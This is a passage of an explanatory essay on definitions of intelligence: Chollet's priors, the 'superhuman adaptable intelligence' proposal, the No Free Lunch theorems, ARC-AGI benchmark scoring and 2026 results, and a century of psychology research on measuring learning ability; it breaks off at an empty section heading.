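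The formula mainly penalises prior knowledge of particular tasks. A good general method of learning contains little information about any one task, so it adds little to a learner's priors. The formula does not favour starting with no assumptions, because such a learner has no basis for generalising and needs an enormous amount of experience, which also lowers its score.

Chollet argues that people who count a system's built-in knowledge as intelligence are confusing intelligence with something it produced. This is convincing for a chess program, whose programmers did the thinking, but less so for an animal, whose innate knowledge is part of how its mind works and didn't come from anyone else's thinking. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) questions the idea of priors altogether. It describes a prior as an awkward summary of someone's beliefs, popular because it is mathematically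 convenient, and doubts that human minds work with priors.

Chen also objects that the deduction for priors would make children more intelligent than adults, since what an adult has already learned counts as prior knowledge. Chollet could accept this result for tasks that children do learn from less information, and say that the adult is more skilled. Chen's other objection is that AI systems would far outrank people, since they can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time. But Chollet's formula counts how much information a learner needs, so it gives no credit for memorising quickly.

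### Giving everyone human priors

For practical tests, Chollet proposes making the priors of humans and machines equal instead of measuring them. No one can remove the knowledge a person was born with, so he would use tasks that require only knowledge all humans share, and let developers give machines the same knowledge. Psychologists call it core knowledge. Gurevich reports that Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler identify four core knowledge systems, for objects, actions, number and space, and possibly a fifth for social partners.

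If every test-taker has these priors and sees the same few examples, the divisor is roughly the same for all of them. An examiner can then compare how many tasks each one solves, without calculating program lengths. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzle tests that Chollet designed on this principle, defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans.

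Pfister and Jud found that Chollet's list of shared knowledge leaves out the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, although some of his puzzles use them. The list includes addition, and some puzzles also use multiplication, which follows from it. Division and prime numbers follow as well, so it is unclear exactly what the shared knowledge includes.

An examiner also can't make sure that a machine knows nothing beyond core knowledge. A puzzle may require only core knowledge, but a language model trained on much of the internet has far more, perhaps including knowledge of many similar puzzles. So an examiner can reasonably assume that two people have equal priors, but would have to check this when comparing a person with a language model.

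Chen considers the human standard anthropocentric, and other critics see a contradiction in calling a human-like ability general. Chollet accepts the restriction because he wants to compare machines with people. The restriction also helps to answer the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asked, in a reply that Gurevich quotes, what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. The best candidate is fluid intelligence, the general capacity to deal with new problems, which Chollet intends his puzzles to measure. On that reading, his definition describes one human ability that machines might share, and someone could accept it without agreeing that it covers everything people mean by intelligence.

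## The proposal to replace generality with adaptability

Chollet measures learning, but he still calls the goal general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers should drop the word "general" because neither people nor machines can be general. The paper proposes aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. Such a system can learn to outperform people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. It doesn't need any of these skills in advance, and is judged by how fast it acquires them.

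The paper, which came out in February 2026, is partly a reply to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk. Two months earlier, one of the paper's four authors, the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, had said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. Hassabis called this "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, and Musk posted "Demis is right", as Benzinga reported.

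### A map of definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of intelligence by whether they require a system to do tasks straight away or to learn them, and by the range of tasks. That range can be everything, everything important, everything people can do, or only the important things people can do. Besides the definitions by Legg and Hutter and by Chollet, the paper covers those by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, by Hassabis, and in OpenAI's charter.

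| Definition | Doing or learning | Tasks | Fault, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Doing | Every computable environment | Not feasible |
| Hendrycks: match a well-educated adult | Doing | What people can do | Not consistent |
| Hassabis: do nearly any cognitive task that people can | Doing | What people can do | Not consistent |
| OpenAI: outperform people at most economically valuable work | Doing | Important things people do | Not assessable |
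| Chollet | Learning | A chosen scope, with people as the reference | Not consistent |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Learning | Everything important | None |

Wang's definition belongs with those that emphasize learning and the widest range of tasks, because his systems must accept any task. The paper lists OpenAI's sentence a second time, credits it to researchers at Google DeepMind and criticizes it for a different reason.

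Doing and learning are less separate than they appear on the map, because scoring well on Legg and Hutter's measure also requires learning.

### Are people general?

According to Goldfeder and colleagues, evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, such as moving around, seeing and planning. They argue that people mistake these for the full range of possible tasks because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, yet it is now fairly easy to write a program that plays much better, so they conclude that he is good only by human standards. On the podcast, LeCun attributed this human limitation to memory, saying that people can't keep track of enough branching sequences of moves.

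Chess is a poor example for this purpose because it shows how limited people's skill is at one task, whereas generality is about how many tasks they can learn at all. Millions of people have learned chess even though evolution did not prepare them for it. The paper's other example is echolocation, which many animals do far better than people. But some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo.

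Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. But he regards the brain as an approximate Turing machine, which could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thinks it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, let alone the Boeing 747.

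The authors answer that people are not general in this sense either. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, and say it would make little difference if it were, because people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems.

Hassabis's standard for generality seems too easy to meet. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from 1982 could run any learning program ever written, and nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. The proposal's standard is too hard to meet. Consider a rule that gives a verdict for every possible set of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, which is about $10^{30}$ cases. Almost all such rules have no pattern, so a system could only store them case by case, and no computer on Earth has room for one. By this standard every system is narrow, including a superhuman adaptable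 one. There also seems to be little reason to learn a rule with no pattern. It would be more useful to know how many of the problems that do have a pattern people can learn, but neither side offers a way to find out.

### Three tests for a definition

The paper sets three tests for any definition used as a field's goal. It must be possible, at least in theory, to build what the definition describes. If the definition is presented as general, it must actually be general. And there must be a clear way to measure progress.

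Chollet fails the second test because he says human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. The authors think the word "general" matters because it leads researchers to imitate people, which they consider too modest a goal, though they expect some readers to call this a quibble. Chollet could drop the word without changing his formula, and the authors say their definition is closer to his than to any other. They disagree with him about using people as the benchmark, since a program can surpass people through self-play or large-scale search without copying them.

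OpenAI's definition fails the third test because an examiner would have to check an ever-growing list of tasks. The authors say speed of adaptation avoids this by providing a single metric. But an examiner still has to measure that speed on particular tasks, and will keep needing new ones because a task the system already knows can't be used to measure how fast it learns.

Legg and Hutter's measure fails the first test because no machine with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. But the measure is a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nobody can reach the end of it. Thermometers work even though no one can cool anything to absolute zero. *From AGI to ASI* uses AIXI in this way, as the endpoint of a continuum. A more serious problem is that nobody can calculate the score, which is a reason to fail the measure on the third test.

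### The No Free Lunch theorem

The proposal's main argument that such wide ability is not feasible is the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved in several versions in the 1990s. According to the theorem, if every possible problem has equal weight, no algorithm does better on average than any other.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with oatmeal. Each morning someone predicts whether the day's bowl will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only whether the earlier bowls were tasty. Over three days, there are eight possible sequences of outcomes. The table gives the number of wrong predictions for three predictors. The first always predicts "tasty". The second predicts "tasty" on the first day and then predicts the previous day's outcome. The third also starts with "tasty" but then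 predicts the opposite of the previous day's outcome.

| What happens | Always "tasty" | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Each predictor gets 12 of its 24 predictions wrong, and so would any of the 128 possible predictors, because every run of earlier bowls is followed by a tasty bowl as often as by a bad one. Two of the three predictors in the table respond to experience and the third ignores it, yet all three do equally well. The theorem therefore applies to learners as much as to systems with fixed skills.

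The result depends on the equal weights. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that under equal weights, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that assuming equal weights amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

Suppose instead that the two unchanging histories, TTT and NNN, have a weight of 1/4 each and the other six have 1/12 each. Always predicting "tasty" still makes an average of 1.5 mistakes, but predicting the same as yesterday makes only 1.17, and predicting the opposite makes 1.83. The theorem also does not apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, because it gives simpler environments more weight.

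Measuring speed instead of ability does not avoid the problem. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) explain in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that the theorem can also apply when an algorithm is scored by the number of tries it needs to find the highest point of an unknown landscape. If all landscapes have equal weight, a program that heads uphill takes as long on average as one that heads downhill. Similarly, an examiner who averaged speed of adaptation over all possible tasks with equal weights would give every learner the same score. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this only by restricting their definition to useful tasks, which also gives tasks unequal weights. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer their definition to Legg and Hutter's.

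The No Free Lunch theorem doesn't support Legg and Hutter either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert says that favouring simple hypotheses is just another assumption about which problems will come up, and is consistent with the theorem. An algorithm does well under unequal weights only if the weights suit it. Everitt and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, no computable search method does much better than random search on average, even when simple landscapes have more weight.

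Legg and Hutter allowed that someone might discover a broader theorem that limits how high computable agents can score. They wrote that if people scored above a limit on feasible machines, it would prove that something in human thought is incomputable. Leike and Hutter later proved that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. This rules out a limit below that score for computable agents as a whole, though machines of a practical size could still have one.

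### Specialists and generalists

The paper also makes the point in terms of energy. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This argument is separate from the theorem, and it assumes that the system divides its energy equally and that effort on one task doesn't help with another, though people who learn algebra can use it in both physics and accounting.

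The authors' better evidence comes from practice. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them when the tasks compete for its capacity. DeepMind designed AlphaFold only to predict protein structures, and it was far more accurate than earlier systems. The authors infer that a system that also had to fold laundry would probably predict protein structures less accurately than a specialized one.

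In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found that very different real problems share a good deal of structure. They rearranged tables of data about airline delays and clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still generalised to new cases, although the tables contained nothing like a picture. The researchers conclude that one flexible learner that prefers simple solutions can handle many kinds of problem, and they note that general-purpose networks have replaced specialised programs in one field after another.

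Recent results also favour generalists more than the proposal suggests. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that in October 2026 an internal version of Claude, its general-purpose language model, found an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that large models often send each input to specialised parts of the network, and they count this as specialisation. But such a model is still a single system that does many things, which is what most people mean by a generalist.

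### Important to whom, and fast by what measure?

The definition covers only tasks that have "utility", which the authors admit they haven't defined. They mention economic value and the agreement of society as possible criteria, and say the choice matters little to their argument. But it seems to matter a lot, because if utility means economic value, a system that quickly learns to trade shares may outrank one that quickly learns to treat a disease of the very poor. The restriction to useful tasks also exempts their own definition from the No Free Lunch theorem.

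The data scientist Eric Siegel, in Machine Learning Times' *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, doubts that a new buzzword will end the industry's hype, but he welcomes speed of adaptation as something people can measure. The measured speed depends on the unit, which the paper does not specify. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero became far stronger than any person after nine hours of training, during which it played 44 million games against itself using about 5,000 chips. A child who plays three games a day for ten years will play about 11,000. In elapsed time, AlphaZero trained almost 10,000 times as fast as the child, but it played about 4,000 times as many games. Its total chip time was about five years.

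LeCun has since suggested another standard. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he says real intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without any prior training. If a system solves the problem at the first attempt, there is no learning period to measure.

Speed also depends on what a system knows beforehand. A system that already has a skill needs no time to learn it, which is why Chollet's formula counts prior knowledge against a system. Goldfeder and colleagues make no such deduction, and they recommend first giving systems a broad stock of knowledge through self-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled data. This is sensible engineering, but it means developers could increase a system's speed of adaptation with more training data, much as they can increase its skill.

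## What tests of learning efficiency have found in AI systems

Chollet released the first ARC-AGI test in 2019, along with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Every task is supposed to be new to the test-taker and to require only the core knowledge that all people share, so a good score should come from learning on the spot. ARC Prize has since released two more versions. Their results bear on whether developers can improve a system's ability to learn by adding training data or built-in knowledge, as they can with its skill.

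### Versions 1 and 2

A puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The same hidden rule, such as "fill every closed shape with red", turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

People find version 1 easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on its private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The winning program in a 2020 competition tried combinations of hand-written operations and solved only about 20%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Language models did even worse, rising from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles, but ARC Prize's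 *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* credited it with an ability to adapt that no earlier GPT model had shown.

Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in each puzzle. People need about five minutes to solve one, compared with 30 seconds in version 1. ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6% that December. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%.

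ARC Prize believes that practice explains part of this. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, a "new" one is so close to a familiar one that the model has little left to learn. As evidence, ARC Prize cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which was given grids of numbers with no mention of the test or of colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours the test uses for those numbers. It had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC data, though this doesn't show how much of its score came from that training.

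### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and a model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. It has to work out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. One of the public games is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

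The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Random play must almost never succeed beyond the introductory levels.

The designers also used program length to check that the games differ from one another. They rejected a pair as too similar if one program that solved both games was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This check is lenient. If each game needs a 1,000-line program and a 1,200-line program can solve both, the saving is only 40%, so the pair passes even though the two solutions share 800 lines. Practice on some of the games could therefore help with others.

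To calibrate the games, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play them in a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. This is what ARC Prize means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. Six or more people finished many of the games, but a typical person would probably not finish them all.

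### The scoring rule

The score depends on how many actions an agent takes compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. For level $l$, let $h_l$ be the human baseline and $a_l$ the number of actions the agent takes. The level score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, the ratio is 0.5 and the level score is 0.25. An agent that takes 200 actions scores 0.01, and one that doesn't finish the level scores 0. The limit of 1.15 prevents an agent that finds a shortcut by chance from inflating its average.

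Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent finishes the first $k$, the game score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Because of the first term, an agent can't make up for failing later levels by being very efficient on early ones. The table shows a hypothetical agent's progress through a five-level game.

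| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3 | 24 | 30 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to about 7.3 out of 15, so the agent gets 49% for the game. The final result is the average over all games.

ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thinks half marks are too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. Without the square, the agent in the table would get 56%. Squaring affects slower agents more, but it doesn't explain the very low scores at launch. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that exceeds five times the human baseline on a level, so every finished level has a ratio of at least 0.2. Without the square, a run's score could therefore be at most five times as high, and the best launch score,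 0.5%, would have been at most 2.5%.

The cut-off itself may matter more, because the levels come in a fixed order. An agent that is cut off because it was slow to understand level 1 never reaches the later levels, even if it would have finished them quickly. ARC Prize calls the cut-off's effect negligible because a level finished after it would earn no more than 4%, but that figure leaves out what the agent might have earned on later levels.

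The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it, or the higher of the middle two counts if an even number finished. Because people who gave up are excluded, the baseline on a hard level may describe two or three able players, and an agent that matches the baseline on every level has done better than most of the people tested. ARC Prize uses the median so that one exceptional player can't set the standard.

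### Results from March to November 2026

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. Scores had changed little by 1 May, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models. Scores rose over the next four months. The table combines the official scores in ARC Prize's *Results* with figures from ARC Prize's report on GPT-6 Astra and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. In the other setup, it uses its developer's system for remembering earlier reasoning.

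| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Developer's memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Not every new model was part of this rise. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash solved 78.1% of version 2 in October but scored only 5.8% on version 3. A model can evidently be good at working out a rule from examples without being good at finding one by acting.

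ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with people level by level. With OpenAI's memory system, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found an almost all-or-nothing pattern. Once a leading model grasps how a game works, it generally acts about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected even a successful AI to explore much more than a person would. Astra's notes give some idea of how it played so efficiently. For each game, it invented a compact notation to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves had to follow.

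Fewer actions don't necessarily mean faster learning, because the count includes both working out the rules and carrying out the solution. A person might spend 20 actions learning the rules of a level and another 30 on a clumsy solution, for a total of 50. An agent that also spends 20 on the rules but solves the level in 15 more would finish in 35, although it learned no faster. ARC Prize has estimated the fewest actions that each level requires once a player understands it. Subtracting that number from each total would partly correct for this, but extra actions caused by clumsy play would still be counted as learning.

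### Memory and tools

OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proved a longstanding mathematical conjecture, did badly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low scores to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages, the score in its own runs rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

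Chollet accepted most of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers such settings fair if the developer offers them to all customers and did not create them for the test. He admitted that different settings make models harder to compare, but thought this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for both setups, but still believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its own notes.

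The standard setup puts a model in roughly the same position as the surgeon with amnesia and a notebook. None of the human players had to work that way, so testing models with the developer's memory system is arguably a fairer comparison with people. The standard setup is still useful for comparing models. It also shows that better memory can't account for the whole rise in scores, because the best score without such help went from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months.

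With a harness that people at Duke University designed for particular games, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that this kind of harness contains its designers' understanding of the games they had seen, and it excludes systems that use one from the official ranking.

More general tools can also help a great deal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on an open model and run without internet access. Its agents tested guesses about a game in short bursts of moves, and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The model's weights never changed in response to the test games, so everything it learned about them was in its context and its files.

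### Practice on similar games

Claude Opus 5 was the first model to do well in the official ranking, and ARC Prize attributed its success to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games had become public. Anthropic could have trained it on many similar games without seeing the private ones. The company hasn't explained the improvement.

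Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness, found a much smaller one. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, about the same as Claude Fable 5, although it was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable models on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning said this pattern is what one would expect from training on games of the same genre.

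Greg Kamradt, one of the people behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that one poor result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later said that Opus 5 had also improved across Witness, but by much less.

In the first of Ning's examples, the player knew the rules before taking any action, so it could not have learned them from the game. This is good evidence that it used prior knowledge there, but it doesn't show that prior knowledge explains most of the ARC-AGI-3 score. The results also don't settle that question for GPT-6 Astra and later models, which improved much further.

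### Actions are expensive and thinking is free

ARC Prize counts only an agent's actions and lets it reason for as long as it likes between them. It chose this measure because it penalises blind trial and error and allows a direct comparison between a person and a machine. Like Chollet's formula, the score ignores computation. Wang would object that the games never test whether an agent can act in time, because they don't change until the player moves.

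Astra's score of 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* therefore plots cost against score. But computing prices fall quickly, and most of a player's fee pays for their time and willingness to take part. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain uses in a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

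### Can a test of learning remain one?

If intelligence is defined as ability across goals, the results are simple to interpret. The best models can now achieve goals in many small game worlds that nobody has described to them, which they could not do a year ago. Judging the models by their capacity to learn also requires knowing what they were trained on before the test. If a developer trained a model on a hundred thousand similar games, Chollet's formula would count whatever carried over as prior knowledge, and the model's efficiency would be lower than its score suggests.

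Even then, the developer would not have built in skill at a particular game, as a chess programmer does, because each private game has its own rules, which a model has to discover by playing. Training can, however, give a model skill at learning games of this kind. People acquire that skill too, and ARC Prize did not exclude players who had spent years on video games. It is unclear how widely the skill applies. ARC Prize says that the games are closed-ended and predictable, unlike most of the world, and that Astra's result does not prove general intelligence.

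Version 1 lasted five years, version 2 about 16 months and version 3 less than six months. The private games were new to the models each time, but developers knew the format once the test had launched. The fairest measure of learning may therefore be the score of a model whose developers had never heard of the test. For version 3, those scores were below 1%, although the harness with the poor memory probably lowered them. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, and the first scores on it will again be the most informative. Faisal reports that it will require new ideas rather than new uses of known ones.

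Another way to make a test more reliable is to control what a system has learned before it starts. Mithil Vakde trained a small network from scratch on nothing but ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports that the network solved 44% of version 1 and 7% of version 2. Leading language models solve more than 90% of version 2, but nobody outside the companies that make them knows how many similar puzzles the models have practised on. The experience of Vakde's network is known almost exactly, as Chollet's definition requires.

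## What psychologists found when they measured learning

Vakde could control what a small network learned before its test, but psychologists cannot do that with people. They have still spent a century testing two predictions that follow if intelligence is the capacity to learn. People who do well on intelligence tests should learn faster than others, and people who improve quickly at one task should also improve quickly at others.

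### The 1921 symposium

The *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading psychologists what they meant by intelligence and printed their answers as a symposium, *Intelligence and Its Measurement* (1921). Colvin, of Brown University, thought it most helpful to treat intelligence as "equivalent to the capacity to learn". He preferred this to definitions based on solving new problems because it also covered animals that learn only by trial and error. His definition excluded instinct, which he said accounts for almost all adaptation in ants, bees and wasps. Edward Thorndike was closer to definitions based on ability, describing intellect as the power to give good responses, judged by truth or fact.

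Colvin noticed that the intelligence tests of his day hardly measured learning. They covered vocabulary, general knowledge and arithmetic, which people had already learned. He defended the tests by assuming that everyone taking them had had the same chance to learn the material, so those who knew less must have less capacity to learn. Measuring people's learning as it happened would not require this assumption.

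### Thirty-nine days of practice

Herbert Woodrow, who called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", ran such a test and reported it in *The Relation Between Abilities and Improvement with Practice* (1938). For 39 days, 56 people practised seven tasks: adding rows of numbers, replacing letters with digits, reproducing patterns of spots from memory, solving anagrams, crossing out certain vowels, estimating lengths and drawing tiny gates as fast as they could. They also took several intelligence tests.

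Average scores rose from 47 to 86 in adding and from 280 to 576 in crossing out vowels. Woodrow found no common factor behind the gains on all seven tasks, though a few gains did go together. For instance, people who improved at crossing out vowels also tended to improve at replacing letters with digits. The gains were almost uncorrelated with intelligence test scores, except in crossing out vowels, where the average correlation was 0.38. By 1946 Woodrow had concluded that the ability to learn was not the same thing as intelligence.

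Part of the explanation is that a gain is the last day's score minus the first day's, so an ability that adds ten points to both scores adds nothing to the gain. An ability can predict gains only if it adds more to the score after practice than before. Woodrow found that this was true of some abilities, such as skill with numbers in the adding task, but not of the general ability that the intelligence tests measured.

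Because he had studied only 56 people, he treated any correlation below 0.26 as probably due to chance. He also pointed out that going from 90 to 95 on a test may take a much larger or much smaller increase in ability than going from 40 to 45. He expected his conclusions about gains to change considerably if scores were put on a different scale.

### Why gains are hard to measure

Suppose scores on a test have a variance of 100, of which 10 is measurement error. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The test's reliability, the share of the variance that is not error, is then 0.9, which is good. Pupils take the test before and after a course, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the gains is 100 + 100 − 2 × 80 = 40. The errors in the two tests don't cancel, so they contribute 10 + 10 = 20. Half the variation in the gains is therefore noise.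 In general, if both tests have reliability $r$ and the same variance, and $c$ is the correlation between them, the reliability of the gain is

$$r_{\text{gain}} = \frac{r - c}{1 - c}$$

Noise like this makes real relationships look weaker. If people's true gains on two tasks correlated at 0.6, and each measured gain had a reliability of 0.5, the measured gains would correlate at only 0.3. Woodrow reduced the noise by averaging scores over several days, which raised the average reliability of his tests to 0.94. With the same correlation of 0.8 between first and last scores, the gains would have a reliability of 0.7, and a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as 0.42. Noise alone therefore probably doesn't explain why he found no general ability to improve.

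Measuring learning by gains also favours people who start with low scores. Two pupils might both improve from a true score of 50 to 60, but luck on the first test gives one a 55 and the other a 45. If both score 60 at the end, the second seems to have learned three times as much. And a pupil who starts at 95 out of 100 can't gain more than five points, however fast she learns.

*Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* (Han, Thompson and Reber, 2025) avoided the ceiling by adjusting the difficulty for each person. Participants pressed keys as circles moved down a screen, and the circles sped up or slowed down to keep everyone at about 80% correct. Nobody told the participants that the circles followed a repeating sequence of 12 positions. The researchers measured learning as the difference in accuracy between this sequence and unfamiliar ones, then repeated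 the procedure with new sequences, up to 12 times.

As a group, participants learned every time, but those who learned one sequence well were no better than others at learning the next. How much people learned was also unrelated to their working memory or processing speed. Han and colleagues suggest that everyone learns from this kind of practice at about the same rate. Alternatively, people may differ, but the measure, a difference between two scores, may be too noisy to detect it. If the measure gives inconsistent results from one occasion to the next, it can't be expected to correlate with an intelligence test.

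### Teaching during the test

In the 1930s the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky described two ten-year-olds who could each solve problems typical of an eight-year-old. With help from an adult, one could solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, but the other only those meant for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the difference between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with help, which an ordinary test would not measure.

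Dynamic testing grew out of this idea and, according to *Learning Potential in Narrative Writing*, the work of the Israeli psychologist Reuven Feuerstein in the 1970s. In one version, the examiner tests a child, teaches them, and then tests them again. In another, the examiner gives increasingly explicit hints and counts how many the child needs.

In practice, it matters whether this predicts later achievement better than a single test does. *Dynamic assessment as a predictor of reading development* (Dixon, Oxley and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 18 studies of children learning to read. In one of them, Dutch children learned to match speech sounds to Hebrew letters in a computer game, then had three minutes to read Dutch words written in those letters. After accounting for ordinary tests, dynamic tests of decoding and of awareness of speech sounds explained another 1 to 21% of the differences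 in how much children's word-reading accuracy improved.

An earlier review of 24 studies, summarised by Dixon and colleagues, covered a wider range of school skills. Dynamic and ordinary tests predicted later achievement about equally well on their own, but using both was better than using ordinary tests alone. So dynamic tests seem more useful as an addition to ordinary tests than as a replacement. They should be most useful for children who have had little chance to learn, for whom Colvin's assumption fails. But none of the 18 reading studies specifically examined how valid dynamic tests were for children from different cultures and language backgrounds.

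The evidence is weaker for tests of general reasoning. *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* (Frey and Niileksela, 2026), written by the editors of a journal issue, describes a new study in which some participants got feedback while solving puzzles about shapes. The feedback improved their scores, especially when it came from a person instead of a computer, but their scores did not predict school performance any better than those of participants who got no feedback. Frey and Niileksela consider it an open question whether watching someone learn adds anything to an ordinary test. The better results in reading may come from teaching children something very close to the skill the researchers wanted to predict.

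### Do students learn at the same rate?

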